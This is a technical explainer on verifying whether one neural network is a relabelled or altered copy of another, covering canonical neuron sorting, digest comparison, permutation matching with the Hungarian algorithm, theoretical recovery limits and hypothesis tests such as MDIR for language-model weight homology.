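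Sorting all the numbers in a weight matrix into one list also removes the effect of relabelling, and *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) uses such lists to look for tampered networks. But the list doesn't record which neuron each weight belongs to. Swapping 0.5 and −1 within the first neuron of the small example above gives a different network with the same list. A relabelled copy must therefore have the same list as the original, but a matching list doesn't prove that a network is a relabelled copy.

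One can also reorder each network's neurons to match a chosen reference network as closely as possible. Erdogan (2025) did this in *Geometric Flow Models over Neural Network Weights* before training a model to generate weights. The resulting order depends on the reference, so two parties would need to use the same reference to compare their results.

### When neurons tie

Ties occur mostly where someone has simplified the weights. A dead neuron, whose activation is zero for every input it receives, still has its own weights and sorts like any other. It ties only if pruning has set its whole row of weights to zero and another neuron's row is also zero.

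Even very low-precision weights rarely produce ties when rows are long. If every weight is +1 or −1, two random rows of 784 weights agree with probability 2⁻⁷⁸⁴, or about 10⁻²³⁶. Ties become a problem when rows are short. One of Kundu's networks, trained on the task of driving a car up a hill, has 2 inputs and 64 neurons in its first hidden layer. With binary weights and no biases, those 64 neurons could have only four different rows.

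When two neurons tie in the sort, their order doesn't matter if their outgoing weights also match. De Sousa Trias and colleagues conclude that the order of two neurons with the same parameters never matters, but they consider only the incoming weights. If the outgoing weights differ, the neurons still have equal activations, but swapping them also swaps their columns in the next layer's weights, so a careless sort could make an exact copy look different from the original.

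Tied neurons can usually be told apart by their weights into the next layer. Suppose pruning has set 20 of the 512 rows in the first hidden layer to zero but left their outgoing weights alone. The verifier first sorts the second-layer neurons by their biases and their incoming weights from the other 492 neurons, then sorts the 20 tied neurons by their outgoing weights. Full colour refinement does this automatically, because each neuron's list includes both the neurons that feed it and the neurons it feeds.

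If groups of tied neurons remain, the verifier can pass them to isomorphism software such as nauty, a program by Brendan McKay that combines refinement with the trial-and-error search described in the previous section. The search only has to consider the neurons that are still tied. The software can also return a canonical ordering, so the rest of the method works as before. The verifier can check any pairing against the weights, so a wrong one would be caught. *Graph automorphisms to obtain Clifford symmetries in open and closed qudit models* (2026) takes the same approach to a problem in quantum physics, using refinement to narrow the search and an exact check to discard false candidates. The software would be slow only on networks like those in the GI-completeness proof.

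Farrugia-Roberts handles ties differently, by removing redundant neurons. For tanh networks with one hidden layer, the algorithm deletes neurons that have no effect, adds the contributions of constant neurons to the output bias and merges duplicates. For example, 2·tanh(x + 1) + 3·tanh(x + 1) becomes 5·tanh(x + 1). It then fixes the signs and sorts the remaining neurons. Two networks get the same result exactly when they are functionally equivalent, which is a broader relation than relabelling. A network with a split neuron can therefore match one without it, although networks with different numbers of useful neurons never match.

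### Transformers

Language models have a different layout, called a transformer, but they also have anchors. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of several hundred to several thousand numbers for each one, called the residual stream. Every layer reads from this list and adds its results to it. Coordinate 17 must therefore mean the same thing in every layer, so anyone who reorders the coordinates has to do so identically throughout the model. *Merging Text Transformer Models from Different Initializations* (2024) treats this as a difficulty, because it leaves fewer ways to align two separately trained models. But it makes an exact copy easier to recognise, because sorting the coordinates once fixes their order for the whole model.

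The sort uses the embedding table, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary and one column for each coordinate. The tokens are anchors, because each row belongs to a particular piece of text. (If the suspect's vocabulary is in a different order, the text of the tokens restores it.) Sorting the columns, each tens of thousands of numbers long, orders the residual stream. The other parts then have a fixed reference, and the verifier can sort them separately in each layer:

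| Part of the model | Where one ordering applies | What to sort by |
|---|---|---|
| Residual-stream coordinates | The whole model | Columns of the embedding table |
| Feed-forward neurons | One layer | Incoming weights from the residual stream |
| Attention heads | One layer | The weights with which each head reads the residual stream |
| Experts | One layer | The router's weights for each expert |

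Feed-forward neurons can be relabelled like the hidden neurons of an ordinary network. Sorting the 8,960 feed-forward neurons in one block of Qwen2.5-1.5B takes about 118,000 comparisons. Many recent models have two sets of incoming weights for each neuron, and both sets have to be reordered in the same way.

An attention head moves as a unit, with all its weight matrices. The layer adds up the results of its heads, so reordering them only reorders the terms of a sum, as *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) explains. The verifier should sort the channels within each head before comparing heads. If the model uses rotary position encoding, which marks a token's position by rotating pairs of channels at different speeds, the channels that compare tokens with one another can't be reordered, so they act as further anchors.

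Experts are parallel feed-forward networks, and a component called the router selects or weights a few of them for each token. *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (2025) proves that, if the router uses all the experts and no two of them are alike, two such layers compute the same function only if their experts are the same up to reordering and their router weights differ by a common shift. The shift isn't a relabelling, but it adds the same amounts to every row of the router's weights, so the rows would sort into the same order and the experts would still line up.

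Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, provides some evidence on how often real models have ties. Each normalisation step in these models multiplies every residual coordinate by a learned number, its gain. In one such step of Llama-3.2-1B, 345 of the 2,048 coordinates have exactly the same gain, so the gains from a single step would be a poor sorting key. But no two coordinates have the same gains in all 33 steps, and the same holds for the other four models Sweeney examined. The lists of 33 gains would therefore be enough to order the whole residual stream. These models also allow the signs of coordinates to be flipped, which would upset a sort based on the embedding table but doesn't change the gains.

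### Same weights, slightly different outputs

A relabelled copy contains exactly the same numbers as the original, but its outputs can differ in the last digits. Relabelling a layer changes the order in which the next layer adds up its inputs, and this can affect the result because computers round after each addition. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, for example, 1 + 100,000,000 rounds to 100,000,000, and subtracting 100,000,000 then gives 0. If the two large numbers cancel first, the answer is 1.

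Rounding usually changes the scores very little. Kundu found differences below 0.00001 in the output scores of the small Atari networks over 4,096 random inputs. Sweeney relabelled seven transformers, also flipping signs where the design allowed it, and the scores changed by at most 0.000128. When Sweeney deliberately left some biases untransformed in one model, the difference was 10.1, so rounding is easy to tell from a real change. Rounding can occasionally affect generated text, because it can decide between two candidate words with almost equal scores, and the two texts may then diverge.

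The verifier should allow a small tolerance when comparing outputs, but none when comparing sorted weights. Sorting moves numbers without doing arithmetic on them, so it introduces no rounding.

### Comparing models without showing them

Because the sorted weights of two relabelled copies are identical, two parties can compare models without revealing them. Each party sorts its own network's weights, writes them to a file and uses a hash function such as SHA-256 to compute a 32-byte digest of the file. Equal digests mean equal files, since the probability of an accidental match is about 10⁻⁷⁷, and nobody can recover the weights from the digest. Digests also take far less storage than weights. Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026) calculate in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* that a registry for comparing weights directly would have to hold about 28 gigabytes for Llama 2 7B and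 4.2 terabytes for Kimi K2. Publishing a digest when a model is finished also gives its owner a dated record, which can help to show whose model came first.

The parties have to agree beforehand on the sorting rule, the number format, the order of the layers, the treatment of ties and every other detail. They even need a rule for zero, because computers store +0 and −0 as different bytes although they count as equal. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) describes a similar scheme that records the storage order of the weights alongside their hashes. A canonical form doesn't need that record because a rule fixes the order. The parties also can't tell from a digest whether the other side hashed the model it actually runs. Whether they can be sure of that depends on who carries out the comparison.

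Hashing cannot show that two networks are nearly equal. Changing the last bit of one of the digit recogniser's 669,706 weights has no noticeable effect on the network, but it gives an unrelated digest. Rounding the weights to 16 bits or training the network for one more step also gives an unrelated digest.

Hashing each array separately helps if somebody has altered only part of a model. In a transformer, each block's feed-forward neurons can be sorted independently of the other blocks, so an untouched block keeps its digests as long as the order of the residual stream coordinates doesn't change. But a small change in the embedding table can swap two coordinates with similar first entries, which reorders the columns in every block. In a plain layered network, a change to the first layer can likewise alter the digests of all later layers. Matching digests therefore show that two networks are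 relabelled copies, but a mismatch rules out only an exact relabelled copy.

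## Can the neurons still be matched after the copy has been altered?

Someone who takes a model will often train it further for a new purpose, round its weights so that it runs on cheaper hardware, or delete small weights to make it faster. Any of these changes gives the file a new digest, but the verifier can usually still tell which neuron of the suspect came from which neuron of the original. Each neuron has hundreds or thousands of weights, and a change that leaves the network useful rarely makes them unrecognisable. Sorting no longer works, so the verifier has to pair the neurons by similarity.

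### Why sorting stops working

Dictionary order depends mostly on the first entry of each row. In a layer of 512 neurons whose first weights follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, neighbouring values near the middle of the range are only about 0.005 apart. If an alteration changes each weight by about 0.01, many neighbours swap places. The wrong order in this layer then scrambles the columns of the next one, so the sorted files differ almost everywhere.

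Fine-tuning can disrupt matching neurons by sorting their weights because it moves nearly every weight a little. Quantisation also creates ties, since many different weights round to the same value. Pruning is even worse for sorting. If it sets 90% of a layer's weights to zero, about 90% of the rows begin with a zero, so their first weights tie. Researchers also test with random noise, whose strength they can choose.

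Once the copy has been altered, the graphs of the two networks are no longer isomorphic. The verifier's task becomes inexact graph matching, which means finding the pairing of vertices that makes the edge labels agree as closely as possible.

### Further training leaves the neurons in place

A correct pairing still exists after these changes, because none of them moves a neuron to another position. This is obvious for rounding, pruning and noise. Training could in principle turn neuron 5 into something like neuron 9 and neuron 9 into something like neuron 5, but the weights of both would have to change a lot, because the distance between two unrelated rows of weights is about 1.4 times the length of either row. Training also doesn't favour the swap, since the swapped network has exactly the same error as the unswapped one.

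Relabelling a network before further training also has the same effect as relabelling it afterwards, because the usual training rules update each weight from its own gradients and ignore its position in the file. If two people train the same network on the same data in the same order, and one shuffles the neurons before training while the other applies the same shuffle afterwards, they end up with the same network apart from rounding and any random choices during training. The verifier therefore has only one permutation per layer to undo.

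The earlier measurements on Qwen2.5-7B and similar models are consistent with this. If a suspect model's weights look unrelated to the original's in file order but match closely after reordering, further training can't explain the difference in order.

### The best pairing as an optimisation problem

Let Wₗ be the original's weights in layer l and Wₗ′ the suspect's. The verifier looks for permutations that put the suspect's neurons back in order and make the total squared difference as small as possible:

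minimise Σₗ ‖Wₗ − Pₗ Wₗ′ Pₗ₋₁ᵀ‖²

Here ‖·‖² is the sum of the squares of a matrix's entries, and P₀ and P_L are again identity matrices because inputs and outputs are anchors. Biases add a similar term for each layer. The minimum is zero exactly when the suspect is a relabelled copy.

Reordering the suspect's weights doesn't change the sum of their squares. Minimising the difference is therefore the same as maximising

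Σₗ ⟨Wₗ, Pₗ Wₗ′ Pₗ₋₁ᵀ⟩

where ⟨A, B⟩ means multiplying the entries in matching positions and adding up the products.

Matching is difficult because each term in the score depends on two unknown permutations at once. Pairing neuron a with a′ in one layer and b with b′ in the next adds the product of the weight from a to b and the weight from a′ to b′ to the score. The problem is a form of quadratic assignment. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) proves that it is NP-hard for networks with two or more hidden layers, and that no polynomial-time method can guarantee even a fixed fraction of the best score unless P = NP. In the worst case, inexact matching is therefore probably harder than the exact test, which is only as hard as graph isomorphism.

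If the order of both neighbouring layers is known, the problem becomes much easier. Everything that depends on Pₗ then fits into one table of scores,

Cₗ = Wₗ Pₗ₋₁ Wₗ′ᵀ + Wₗ₊₁ᵀ Pₗ₊₁ Wₗ₊₁′

whose entry in row i and column j measures how well the suspect's neuron j fits the original's neuron i. The first half compares their incoming weights and the second half their outgoing ones. What remains is a linear assignment: choose one entry in each row and each column so that the total is as large as possible. In a network with one hidden layer, the neighbours are the inputs and outputs, so a single linear assignment finds the best pairing for the whole network.

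### The Hungarian algorithm

The standard method for linear assignment is the Hungarian algorithm. Its input is an n × n table of scores and its output is the one-to-one pairing with the highest total. For example:

| | Suspect 1 | Suspect 2 | Suspect 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Original 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Original 3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

Original neurons 1 and 2 both score highest with suspect neuron 1, so they can't both have their best match. Pairing suspect 1 with neuron 1, which has the higher score, leaves neuron 2 with suspect 2 and gives a total of 0.9 + 0.2 + 0.7 = 1.8. The best pairing matches neuron 1 with suspect 2 and neuron 2 with suspect 1, for a total of 0.8 + 0.8 + 0.7 = 2.3.

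To find the pairing with the highest total score, the algorithm first subtracts each score from the largest one, 0.9, so that the best pairing becomes the one with the smallest total. It can then subtract a constant from any row or column without changing which pairing is best, because every pairing uses exactly one cell from each row and column. Subtracting the smallest entry in each row and then in each column leaves zeros at (1, 1), (1, 2), (2, 1) and (3, 3). The cells (1, 2), (2, 1) and (3, 3) form a complete pairing with a total of zero, and no entry is negative, so no other pairing can have a smaller total. In larger tables the zeros often don't contain a complete pairing at first, and the algorithm keeps adjusting rows and columns until they do.

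The running time grows with n³, which is about 134 million steps for 512 neurons. The algorithm returns a pairing for any table, even one comparing two unrelated networks, so the verifier still has to check whether the score is higher than expected by chance.

### Matching layer by layer

Ainsworth and colleagues designed their algorithm in order to merge separately trained networks, but it applies equally to a suspected copy:

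1. Start with every layer of the suspect in its present order.
2. Visit the hidden layers in random order. For each one, compute Cₗ from the current order of its neighbours and solve the linear assignment.
3. Repeat until a full round changes nothing.

This is called coordinate descent. No step can lower the total score and there are finitely many orderings, so the algorithm always stops, typically after seconds or a few minutes. It may stop at an ordering that isn't the best one.

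With a relabelled copy, a middle layer that is matched early gets an essentially random pairing, because the layers on both sides are still shuffled. But the first and last hidden layers are next to the network's inputs and outputs, whose order is fixed. Suppose the first hidden layer has 784 inputs and feeds 512 neurons, and the weights have variance 1. A correct pair then scores about 784 from the incoming weights alone, while a wrong pair scores around 0, give or take 36. The first layer is therefore matched correctly even when the second is wrong, and the alignment spreads inwards over later rounds.

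Later work has mostly addressed the random order in which Git Re-Basin visits layers. *C²M³* (Crisostomi, Fumero and colleagues, 2024) found that the accuracy of networks merged with Git Re-Basin varied by up to 10% with that order. Its own method solves an assignment for every layer at once, moves only part of the way towards the answer and repeats, and it gave the same result every time. The paper also points out that when Git Re-Basin matches A to B, the pairing need not be the reverse of the one it finds from B to A. The outcome of a dispute shouldn't depend on which network the verifier loads first, so it is sensible to run the match in both directions.

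Horioka, Chiba and Uranishi (2026), in *Progressive Permutation Alignment with Temperature-Controlled Spectral Sharpening*, match neurons from the input towards the output, starting with soft pairings that gradually become permutations. They align separately trained networks that encode three-dimensional scenes, and they remark that most existing methods already solve the artificial task of recovering a known shuffle. The improvements therefore matter most for networks that never shared weights, and a verifier with a real copy can often use the simple algorithm.

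The basic method is still in use. *DeepWeightFlow* (2026) uses it to put the neurons of different networks in a common order before training a model to generate weights. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) adapts it to language models, with one assignment for the feed-forward neurons of each layer and another for whole attention heads.

### Find the Lady

De Sousa Trias and colleagues tested directly whether neurons can be put back in order after a network has been altered. As described earlier, ranking neurons by the size of their weights failed because the sizes are too close together. For example, a row of 512 random weights with standard deviation 1 has a length of about 22.6, and most rows fall within 0.7 of that. Among 512 such rows, neighbouring lengths near the middle of the range typically differ by 0.0035. Adding noise with a tenth of the weights' standard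 deviation shifts each length by about 0.1 relative to the others, nearly 30 times that difference.

They then compared the directions of the rows. For each neuron of the original, their method picks the neuron in the same layer of the suspect with the highest cosine similarity. It then reorders the suspect's layer and the next layer's columns to match, and moves on to the next layer. Because it matches each row separately, it can choose the same suspect neuron twice, unlike the Hungarian algorithm.

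The experiments shuffled one layer in each of nine networks, altered the weights and measured the share of neurons that went back to their original positions. The table gives this share for four of the networks, with the network's error in brackets. For the three image classifiers (VGG-16, ResNet-101 and ViT-B/32), the error is the percentage of wrong answers. For YOLO-v5n, which finds objects in photographs, it is 100 minus a standard detection score. Noise strength is in multiples of the standard deviation of the layer's weights.

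| Alteration | VGG-16 | ResNet-101 | ViT-B/32 | YOLO-v5n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% (10.0) | 100% (22.6) | 100% (24.1) | 100% (48.7) |
| 10% more training | 100% (9.9) | 100% (22.5) | 100% (24.1) | 100% (46.0) |
| Rounding to 6 bits | 100% (10.0) | 100% (25.1) | 100% (29.6) | 100% (89.1) |
| Rounding to 2 bits | 100% (87.7) | 9.9% (99.9) | 100% (99.8) | 56.5% (100) |
| Deleting the smallest 95% of weights | 100% (12.1) | 97.1% (24.6) | 100% (25.6) | 51.8% (51.1) |
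| Noise of strength 1 | 100% (10.3) | 100% (23.2) | 100% (24.1) | 75.7% (79.0) |
| Noise of strength 5 | 100% (27.1) | 76.1% (41.4) | 100% (37.1) | 16.1% (98.5) |
| Noise of strength 10 | 93.5% (56.6) | 12.7% (83.0) | 99.2% (84.0) | 5.5% (99.2) |

After fine-tuning, every neuron could still be matched in all nine networks. Rounding generally made the networks useless before the matching failed. After pruning or added noise, however, a copy can stay useful even though many neurons in one layer can no longer be matched. Deleting 95% of the layer's weights hardly affected YOLO-v5n, but only about half of the layer's neurons could be matched afterwards. In the image-segmentation network DeepLab-v3, noise of strength 7 left 41% of the neurons matched, while the error rose only from 32 to about 38. Even so, the suspect's other layers may still match, and matching half of a layer is far more than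 chance would give.

The test was also easier than a real case because only one layer's neurons were out of order. The verifier knew the order of the neurons in the preceding layer, and therefore which incoming weights to compare.

A high cosine doesn't prove that a neuron is unchanged, because multiplying all of its incoming weights by a positive constant leaves the cosine at 1. De Sousa Trias and colleagues altered a pedestrian detector in this way so that it no longer detected pedestrians, although every cosine stayed at 1. They recommend also comparing the lengths of the rows of weights.

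### How similar is an altered neuron to its former self?

A short calculation explains most of these results. Take a row of d random weights with variance 1 and add independent noise with standard deviation s to each. The product of the old and new rows is about d. Their lengths are about √d and √(d(1 + s²)). The cosine between them is therefore about

1/√(1 + s²)

which is 0.995 for s = 0.1, 0.707 for s = 1 and 0.316 for s = 3. Two unrelated rows have a cosine of about 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√d, or 0.044 for rows of 512 weights. So even when the noise is as large as the weights themselves, a neuron's true partner stands 16 standard deviations above the typical stranger.

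A neuron is matched correctly only if its cosine with its true partner is higher than its cosine with every unrelated neuron. The last convolutional layer of ResNet-101 has 2,048 filters with 512 weights each, so the highest cosine among the 2,047 unrelated rows is typically about 0.15. If the experiment used this layer, the calculation predicts that about 83% of the neurons should be recovered at noise 5 and 13% at noise 10. The measured figures are 76.1% and 12.7%. The VGG-16 layer that De Sousa Trias and colleagues use as their running example has 512 filters with 2,304 weights each. For that layer, the predicted recovery at noise 10 is about 95%, and the measured figure is 93.5%. VGG-16 tolerates more noise mainly because its rows are longer.

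If the weights run from −4 to 4 standard deviations and the copier rounds them to 4 bits (16 levels), the rounding error is about 0.14 standard deviations, and the cosine between the original and altered rows stays near 0.99. Pruning 90% of normally distributed weights leaves a cosine of about 0.66, and pruning 99% leaves 0.29, because the few large weights that survive account for much of the row's length.

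The language models discussed earlier show roughly how much further training changes a network. Instruction training left cosines above 0.99, equivalent to noise below 0.14. The long retraining on computer code that produced Qwen2.5-Coder-7B left an average cosine of 0.64, equivalent to noise of about 1.2. These equivalents are rough because retraining isn't random noise, but both are far below the strengths at which matching failed in the classifiers.

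### The theoretical limit

Statisticians study this kind of task under the name of planted matching: someone hides a true pairing in random data, and the problem is to recover it. One motivation is tracking particles that look alike from one photograph to the next. Kunisky and Niles-Weed (2021), in *Strong recovery of geometric planted matchings*, start with n random points in d dimensions, add noise of standard deviation s to every coordinate and shuffle the points. If the points are rows of weights, this is a simple model of one layer of an altered copy. The most likely pairing is the solution of a linear assignment. When d is much larger than log n, they prove that this pairing is entirely correct, with probability approaching 1 as n grows, if

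s² < d / (4 ln n)

For 512 neurons with 512 weights each, ln n is 6.24, so the limit is s² ≈ 20.5, or s ≈ 4.5. At that limit, the cosine between a neuron and its altered version is about 0.22.

Dai, Cullina and Kiyavash (2019), in *Database Alignment with Gaussian Features*, reached the same limit from a different problem, matching anonymous records in two databases. They measure how much the two versions of a record reveal about each other by their mutual information, which in this model is

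I = (d/2) ln(1 + 1/s²)

Perfect recovery is possible when I is slightly more than 2 ln n. When I is clearly below that and the records are long, every algorithm provably makes at least one mistake, almost surely. So no method could achieve perfect recovery at a much lower I than linear assignment does.

In a later paper, Dai, Cullina and Kiyavash (2023), in *Gaussian Database Alignment and Gaussian Planted Matching*, compare it with the simpler rule of choosing the best match for each row separately, which is essentially the rule in the Find the Lady experiments. For 512 neurons with 512 weights each, their thresholds give:

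| Goal | Method | Information needed | Largest noise s | Cosine at that noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every neuron correct | Row by row | 4 ln n | 3.1 | 0.30 |
| Every neuron correct | Linear assignment | 2 ln n | 4.5 | 0.22 |
| All but a vanishing share correct | Either | ln n | 6.4 | 0.16 |

Kunisky and Niles-Weed conjectured that linear assignment would misplace a fixed share of the points as soon as the noise passed the limit for perfect recovery. The last row of the table contradicts this for long weight vectors, because the share of mistakes still tends to zero until the noise reaches the higher limit.

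These theorems hold in the limit of large n, so the figures for 512 neurons are approximate. By the calculation in the previous section, the row-by-row rule would still mismatch about a third of the neurons at noise 6.4. The theorems also assume independent, normally distributed weights, but trained neurons can resemble one another.

Larger networks are easier to match because the limit in the formula depends directly on the length of the rows but only on the logarithm of the number of neurons. Each of the 8,960 feed-forward neurons in a block of Qwen2.5-1.5B has 1,536 incoming weights in one of its weight matrices, which raises the limit for perfect recovery to about 6.5.

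### Matching by responses instead of weights

The verifier can also match neurons by their activations. In activation matching, the verifier feeds the same inputs to both networks, records each neuron's activations, and uses the inner products of these records as the score table. A neuron's activation doesn't depend on how the earlier layers are ordered, so the verifier can solve a separate linear assignment for each layer and avoid the NP-hard joint problem. *Model Merging* (2026) still presents activation matching and weight matching as the two standard approaches. When Ainsworth and colleagues merged separately trained networks, the two methods performed similarly, but weight matching was far faster and needed no data.

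Neurons' responses can be less distinctive than their weights. De Sousa Trias and colleagues found two neurons in VGG-16 whose outputs had a cosine of 1 on the inputs they checked, although the cosine between their weights was −0.02. They also tried designing an input that makes all the neurons of a layer respond as differently as possible, so that the verifier could rank the neurons by response. The gaps between the responses were initially larger than 1, but after 1% more training, the ranking put only 10% of the neurons back in the right place. Using a separate input for each neuron still worked after every alteration they tested, but storing the inputs took more memory than storing the network.

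The inputs that Li and colleagues used to restore watermarks are a compromise between these two designs. They give each neuron in a layer a codeword of 160 binary digits and prepare one input, called a trigger, for each digit. With the network frozen, they adjust each trigger until every neuron's response is near 0 or near 2.5, depending on that digit of the neuron's codeword. To identify a neuron later, the verifier runs the triggers, rounds each response to the nearer of the two values and finds the closest codeword. For a layer of 128 neurons, the code still works when up to 64 of the 160 digits are wrong.

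With these triggers, the method returned 98.4% of the neurons in a shuffled layer to the right position, compared with 1.0% for ordinary training images and 2.3% for random noise. Guessing among 128 neurons would give 0.8%. The method may not be able to reach perfect accuracy, because about 2% of the neurons output zero for every input.

Further training and pruning shift the neurons' responses, so Li and colleagues also made hardened triggers that work on six altered versions of the network as well as on the original. These scored slightly lower than the ordinary ones on an unaltered network, at 97.2%, but did better after alterations. On a ResNet-18 that had been both fine-tuned and shuffled, the ordinary triggers restored 69–83% of watermark verifications, depending on the watermark, and the hardened ones restored 75–90%. With pruning, the ranges were 54–78% and 74–84%.

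De Sousa Trias and colleagues object that this method never reaches 100% and that Li and colleagues tested it only on early layers. Weight matching seems the better choice for an ordinary dispute because it needs no prepared inputs and made no errors after fine-tuning. With triggers, however, a mistake in one layer doesn't affect the next.

### How a wrong match spreads

Errors in weight matching can carry over from one layer to the next. If the verifier pairs the wrong neurons in the first hidden layer, the corresponding columns of the second layer's weights are misplaced, so every row in that layer has some entries compared with unrelated numbers. If a share f of the columns is misplaced, the cosine between the rows of correctly paired neurons falls from c to about (1 − f)c.

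In a wide network, a single mistake has little effect; with 512 neurons, swapping two lowers the cosines in the next layer by only 0.4%. At noise 1, where c is 0.707, more than half of the columns would have to be wrong before the cosine fell to 0.30, the level at which the row-by-row rule begins to make mistakes. Moderate errors therefore tend to disappear in the next layer. Larger errors grow from layer to layer, because a badly matched layer gives the next one even more wrong columns, and after a few layers the pairing is random.

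Matching is less reliable in narrow layers. In the digit network, each neuron of the second hidden layer has only 16 incoming weights, so the cosines between unrelated rows have a standard deviation of 0.25, and the highest of 15 such cosines is typically about 0.4. A few wrong pairs in the first hidden layer, combined with a strong alteration, can cause wrong pairs in the second.

Horioka and colleagues attribute Git Re-Basin's failures on difficult networks to this chain of errors, because the method commits to a definite pairing at every step. They instead match the layers in order from the input and delay the final choice of pairings. Repeating the matching also helps. Each layer's score includes its outgoing weights, so a correctly matched later layer can correct errors in an earlier one. The output neurons are also anchors, so a verifier can match a network once from the input side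 and once from the output side. For a true copy with moderate alterations, the two pairings should agree in the middle layers.

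## How strong must a match be before it is evidence of copying?

A matching algorithm returns a pairing and a score even for unrelated networks, so the verifier has to know what scores unrelated networks get before treating a score as evidence.

### The hypothesis test

The standard tool is a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is that the two networks were trained from independent random starting weights, and the alternative is that their weights derive from a common source (weight homology). The verifier picks a statistic, such as the average cosine similarity between matched neurons, and computes the p-value, the probability of a score at least as high as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true. If the p-value is below a threshold fixed in advance, the verifier rejects the null hypothesis.

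A tiny p-value rules out only independent starting weights as an explanation for the match. It doesn't show who copied from whom, and it isn't the probability that the accused is innocent. The null hypothesis is about the starting weights, not the training data or the networks' behaviour, so it still holds if two companies independently initialise the same design and train it on the same text.

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues) tests the null hypothesis that two models were trained independently. It does this by simulating "exchangeable" copies of each model, versions that would have been just as likely if the hypothesis were true. Relabelling neurons is a simple way to make such copies. Training is as likely to produce a network as any relabelling of it, so an independently trained suspect could equally well have had its neurons in any other order. The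 verifier can compare the two files position by position, then shuffle the suspect's neurons 999 times and count how many shuffled versions match the original at least as closely as the unshuffled suspect does. If none does, the p-value is 1 in 1,000.

Shuffling the neurons gives a null distribution only if they are still in their original positions. If the copy's neurons have been relabelled, the verifier has to use the score of the best pairing between the two networks' neurons, which is the same for every shuffle. The null distribution then has to come from another source.

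### The best of n! pairings

Suppose two unrelated layers each have 512 neurons, with 512 random weights per neuron. If the verifier fixes a pairing in advance, the average cosine between paired neurons is about 0, with a standard deviation of about 0.002. But linear assignment picks the best of 512!, or about 10¹¹⁶⁶, pairings, and the best one has an average cosine of about 0.13. The unrelated layers therefore score more than 60 standard deviations above the average for a fixed pairing.

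The effect is larger in narrow layers. For two unrelated copies of the digit network's second hidden layer, with 16 neurons and 16 incoming weights each, the best pairing has an average cosine of about 0.37.

One way to judge a match is to compare the original with many networks known to be unrelated to it and see how high the scores go. This is sound, but 90 such comparisons can't support a p-value much below 1%. A calculation can give smaller p-values if the null distribution is simple enough.

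### From embeddings to a rotation

Zhang and Goldstein (2026), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, found a case where a match is evidence of copying. Their method, MDIR, compares the embedding tables of two language models. The verifier keeps only the rows for tokens in both vocabularies, so only the order of the n columns, one per coordinate of the residual stream, can differ.

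Let E be the original's table and E′ the suspect's. The method has four steps:

1. Multiply the tables to get the n × n matrix M = EᵀE′. Its entry in row i and column j is the inner product of the original's column i and the suspect's column j.
2. Split M into a symmetric stretch and a rotation U. This is called the polar decomposition. (Here "rotation" includes mirror reflections.)
3. Use linear assignment on the entries of U to find the permutation that U resembles most. Call the total of the chosen entries the trace, c.
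4. Convert c into a p-value.

The second step finds the rotation U that brings E as close as possible to E′. This step is needed because the columns of an embedding table resemble one another, so M can have large entries even between columns that don't correspond. For example, suppose E has the rows (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1), and the suspect has the two columns swapped. Then M has the rows (1, 2) and (2, 1). The 2s show the swap, but the other entries are not zero. The polar decomposition separates M into a stretch, EᵀE, with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), and a rotation with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), which is the swap. For a relabelled copy, U is always the permutation itself and c equals n, its largest possible value.

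### From the trace to a p-value

If the models are unrelated, Zhang and Goldstein assume that U is a uniformly random rotation. Each of its entries is then around ±1/√n, and for any one permutation fixed in advance, the trace behaves almost like a standard normal variable, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The probability that it exceeds c is at most about exp(−c²/2). The method chooses the best of n! permutations, and the probability that at least one of them exceeds c is at most the sum of their separate probabilities. So

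p ≤ n! · exp(−c²/2)

The bound includes the factor n! because the search covers all n! permutations. For n = 896, the natural logarithm of n! is about 5,199, so the bound falls below 1 only when c²/2 is more than 5,199, or c is above about 102. This threshold is sensible because the best permutation for a random rotation of this size has a trace of about 91. The maximum is 896, so a match has to reach about 11% of it. For a model with 4,096 coordinates, the threshold is about 245, or only 6% of the maximum, because the maximum grows in proportion to n while the threshold grows only a little faster than √n.

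### A copy with new embeddings

The value 896 comes from an experiment with the small language model Qwen2.5-0.5B. Zhang and Goldstein deleted its embedding table, replaced it with zeros and trained the model on about 12 billion tokens of text using another model's vocabulary. They kept all the other weights as starting values. At intervals they compared the new embeddings with the deleted ones:

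| Tokens of training (billions) | Trace | p-value | Coordinates paired correctly, of 896 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.64 | 94.5 | Not significant | 110 |
| 3.28 | 179.6 | 10⁻⁴⁷⁵⁰ | 828 |
| 4.82 | 254.6 | 10⁻¹¹⁸¹³ | 896 |
| 12.05 | 325.9 | 10⁻²⁰⁸⁰⁶ | 896 |

The formula reproduces these figures. A trace of 94.5 is below 102, so the bound is larger than 1 and gives no information. For a trace of 179.6, c²/2 is about 16,128. Subtracting 5,199 leaves 10,929, which gives a p-value of about 10⁻⁴⁷⁴⁶. This differs slightly from the published value because the trace is rounded.

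The new embeddings line up with the old ones even though they started from zero. The inherited layers read the residual stream in the old coordinates, so training could reduce the model's errors most easily by fitting the new embeddings to those coordinates.

The first row also shows how cautious the test is. A random pairing puts one coordinate in its right place on average, and the probability that it puts 110 or more in their right places is about 10⁻¹⁷⁸. Anyone who knew that the file order had survived could therefore already see the relation clearly after 1.64 billion tokens. MDIR doesn't use that knowledge, which a verifier facing a disguised copy wouldn't have.

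### Is the bound right?

The p-value depends on a claim about random rotations and on the assumption that unrelated models produce them.

Zhang and Goldstein derive the factor exp(−c²/2) from large deviation theory, the mathematics of very rare events. Their theorem describes the logarithm of the probability as n goes to infinity, for c up to n/2, and they omit an unknown constant from the resulting bound. By itself, this limit doesn't guarantee anything at n = 896.

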